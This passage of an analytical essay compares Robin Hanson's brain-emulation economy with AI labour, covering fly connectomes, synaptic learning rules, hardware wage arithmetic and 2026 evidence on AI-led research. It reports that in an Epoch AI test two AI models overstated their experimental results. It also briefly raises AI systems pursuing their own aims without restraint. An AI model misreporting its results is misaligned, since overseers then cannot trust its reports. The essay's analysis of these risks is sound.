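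Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* rejected the company's label and asked the field to agree on definitions and tests. The problem returned in September, when hobbyists used the new male fly map to play video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) answered in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome accounted for most of the performance.

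Mineault explains that a connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, or how each cell responds electrically. The brain model behind Eon's fly fills these gaps by giving every neuron the same properties and multiplying every synapse count by one constant, which its makers found by trial and error. The male fly map does improve on the one Eon used by including the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so a future model could send commands to the body through the fly's actual wiring.

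Flies are also easier to emulate than mammals, because their wiring is similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what they do. In the mammalian cortex, much more depends on what the animal has learned.

### The missing rules of learning

A connectome shows a brain at one moment, but a living brain keeps changing. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain grows new ones and removes others over days or weeks. Zanichelli and colleagues think the rules behind these changes may matter as much as the connectome, and they don't count a model without those rules as even a minimal emulation. Eon's fly model lacks them, so it can't form long-term memories.

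The best-known candidate depends on timing. If one neuron fires just before the neuron it connects to, their synapse gets stronger, and if it fires just after, the synapse gets weaker. In a common version, the change in strength is

Δ*w* = *A* e^(−Δ*t*/τ) if the first neuron fires first

Δ*w* = −*B* e^(−Δ*t*/τ) if it fires second

where Δ*t* is the gap between the two signals, τ is a few tens of milliseconds, and *A* and *B* set the largest possible changes. With τ at 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61 percent of the maximum change and a gap of 60 produces 5 percent. This simple rule gives wrong answers when neurons fire in rapid bursts. It also has no place for sleep, hormones or stress, all of which affect what people remember.

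Small errors in a learning rule can compound. If a simulated synapse gained 0.1 percent too much strength every day, it would be 44 percent too strong after a year. At 1 percent a day, it would be 38 times as strong as it should be. Real brains have ways of keeping such growth in check, but an emulation would need accurate models of those as well.

Measuring the rules is difficult because the methods that can see individual synapses destroy the tissue, so researchers can examine each brain only once. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and preserve them at different times for inspection. The 2026 LessWrong estimate is around $100 million for a million such measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a brain.

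An em that began with a lawyer's memories would need almost no long-term learning to do short jobs. But Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from many people's data and without any one person's memories. A generic em would have to go to school. Twenty subjective years of schooling at five times human speed would take four calendar years and, at $40,000 an hour for hardware, cost about $1.4 billion. Its owner would pay this only once, since the graduate could be copied, but the schooling would be wasted if the em's learning rules were wrong.

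### Could AI build the emulations?

Schons doubts that AI will shorten the timeline much. Software can speed up proofreading, but the slow steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry limits their speed. A pipeline with dozens of steps in sequence also gains little when only some of them get faster.

The LessWrong estimate assumes a superhuman AI with about $10 billion of equipment. The AI would still have to wait one to three months for each batch of neurons to mature, and test the method on whole mouse brains before preserving, slicing and scanning a human one. This might take six months if everything worked the first time. It would more likely take over a year, and a cautious project would also test the method on monkeys. These are guesses about laboratory work that nobody has done, but the argument that some of the waiting can't be skipped is convincing.

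Emulation might therefore arrive soon after superhuman AI and still be too late for Hanson's scenario, because AI would already supply the skilled labour. According to the same estimate, a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 H100 chips, so the 20,000 chips that hold one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model.

Andregg thinks emulation would matter more if AI arrives first, because uploaded people could "keep up with AI" and bring human values with them. On current chips they would reach perhaps five times human speed, at enormous cost. Some people would surely pay for an emulation of themselves in the hope of living longer, but Hanson's economy needs employers to have a reason to hire emulations.

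### Which claims carry over to AI workers

| Part of the argument | Ems | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each copy that learns needs its own store of synapses | Many copies can share one stored model |
| Saved states | An em can restart from any saved moment | Each new session normally starts from the same trained model |
| Pay | Hardware, plus whatever the em insists on | Hardware, plus the owner's profit |
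| Skills | Everything the original person could do | Uneven, and improving task by task |
| Motives | Those of the person scanned | Whatever training produced |
| What gets copied most | Minds that accept low pay and short lives | Systems that developers and customers choose |

The part of the argument about copying applies best to AI. AI sessions already closely resemble Hanson's one-day "spurs", since they start from a saved state, do a task and stop. Adding an AI copy also takes less memory than adding an em. Ems soon diverge as they learn, so each needs its own couple of petabytes, while copies of an AI model can use the same stored numbers and differ only in the text they are working on.

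The part of the argument about speed is harder to apply to AI. An AI company can run a model faster by spreading it over more chips or giving each chip fewer users, but the model's speed has no fixed ratio to the speed of human thought. The same system may write a program in minutes and then fail at something a person finds easy, so there is no single speed-up factor to put into Hanson's formulas.

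His wage equation still works. Suppose one running copy of a model does one person's job and occupies 8 to 16 chips at about $34,000 each. With interest at 5 percent and hardware prices halving every two years, the hardware has to earn

0.397 × $272,000 = $108,000 a year

0.397 × $544,000 = $216,000 a year

or $12 to $25 for every hour of the year, before electricity. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $16 to $32. A human who does only what the model can do will struggle to charge more than that, and the limit falls as hardware gets cheaper. It may already be lower, because one running copy usually serves many customers at once.

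Two things could keep the price of AI work above this level. A company with the only capable model can set its own price until a rival appears, as the owner of the only em lawyer could. And a model that does 90 percent of a job may raise the pay of the person who does the rest, though in office work an em would do the whole job.

Ems would refuse to be copied for less than a certain wage, which is one limit on how far wages can fall. That limit disappears with AI, because developers don't ask a model's permission to copy it and the pay goes to the system's owner.

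### Which claims depend on human minds

Hanson could predict that ems would marry, take breaks and value their reputations because he assumed they would be people. Training an AI on human writing doesn't justify the same predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. A true emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't. AI systems learn from vastly more than one diary and can describe human motives in great detail, but that doesn't mean they have those motives.

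Selection also works differently, because the attitudes that spread among ems are those of the minds most willing to be copied, whereas an AI model spreads because a company thinks it will sell. That could favour honesty if customers can recognise it, or flattery if they can't. Developers can also retrain a model to change its behaviour, while Hanson assumed nobody could usefully alter an em beyond small adjustments.

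Hanson's case for peace between ems and humans also becomes much weaker, because AI systems have no retirement to protect. If they remain obedient tools, the danger to ordinary people comes mainly from the systems' owners. If they come to pursue their own aims, his comparison of humans to respected pensioners gives no reason to expect restraint.

An employer choosing an emulation could check decades of the original person's conduct. A new AI model has no such record, though its developers can run thousands of tests on it that nobody could run on a job applicant. It is unclear which safeguard is better, because a trustworthy person might change a great deal after being copied and sped up.

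AI also isn't limited to human ability. Hanson's em era lasts only while minds become faster and more numerous without becoming much cleverer. With AI, the workers can from the start be the same kind of system they are improving, so there may be no separate period of human-level minds.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

If the transferable part of the argument is right, AI labour should become abundant first, and research and output should then speed up wherever labour was the main constraint. AI labour has begun to become abundant. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the increase is more credible than the exact percentages.

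Even taken at face value, 26 percent implies a modest gain. If Claude took that share of the work completely off people's hands and they spent all the time saved on the rest, research would go faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

A tenfold gain would require AI to take over 90 percent of the work. Supervising the AI takes up some of the time saved, though AI could also increase the total amount of work done by trying ideas that nobody would have had time to try.

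Software sales are a harsher test, because code has to become a product that somebody wants. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. If we treat the extra code as faster coding and apply Amdahl's law, about 64 percent of the work behind a release was something other than coding, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent. This probably overstates the bottleneck, since some of the extra code may have improved existing products, and firms have had little time to reorganise. But we should expect some bottleneck when coding gets faster and design, testing and winning customers' attention do not.

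Checking results is a further bottleneck in research. In Epoch AI's October test, the better of the two models achieved 15 percent of the human training method's gain and the weaker one 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Copying a model that misreports its experiments doesn't fix this, because somebody has to check every copy's reports. With ems, an employer could avoid the problem by copying a scientist known for careful work. Two newer models did better in the same test, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about AI's ability to invent methods.

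The strongest sign of acceleration comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Its *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) uses figures OpenAI had just published on how well its base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, whereas the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

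At Anthropic, AI was leading less than 1 percent of research in February. If OpenAI was in a similar position, AI-led research can't have started the acceleration, although AI that wrote code for human researchers may have helped. Larger computers, better data or a few good human ideas could also explain it. In a runaway loop, each round of improvement would arrive sooner than the last, and less than a year of faster progress is too short to distinguish that from a single jump.
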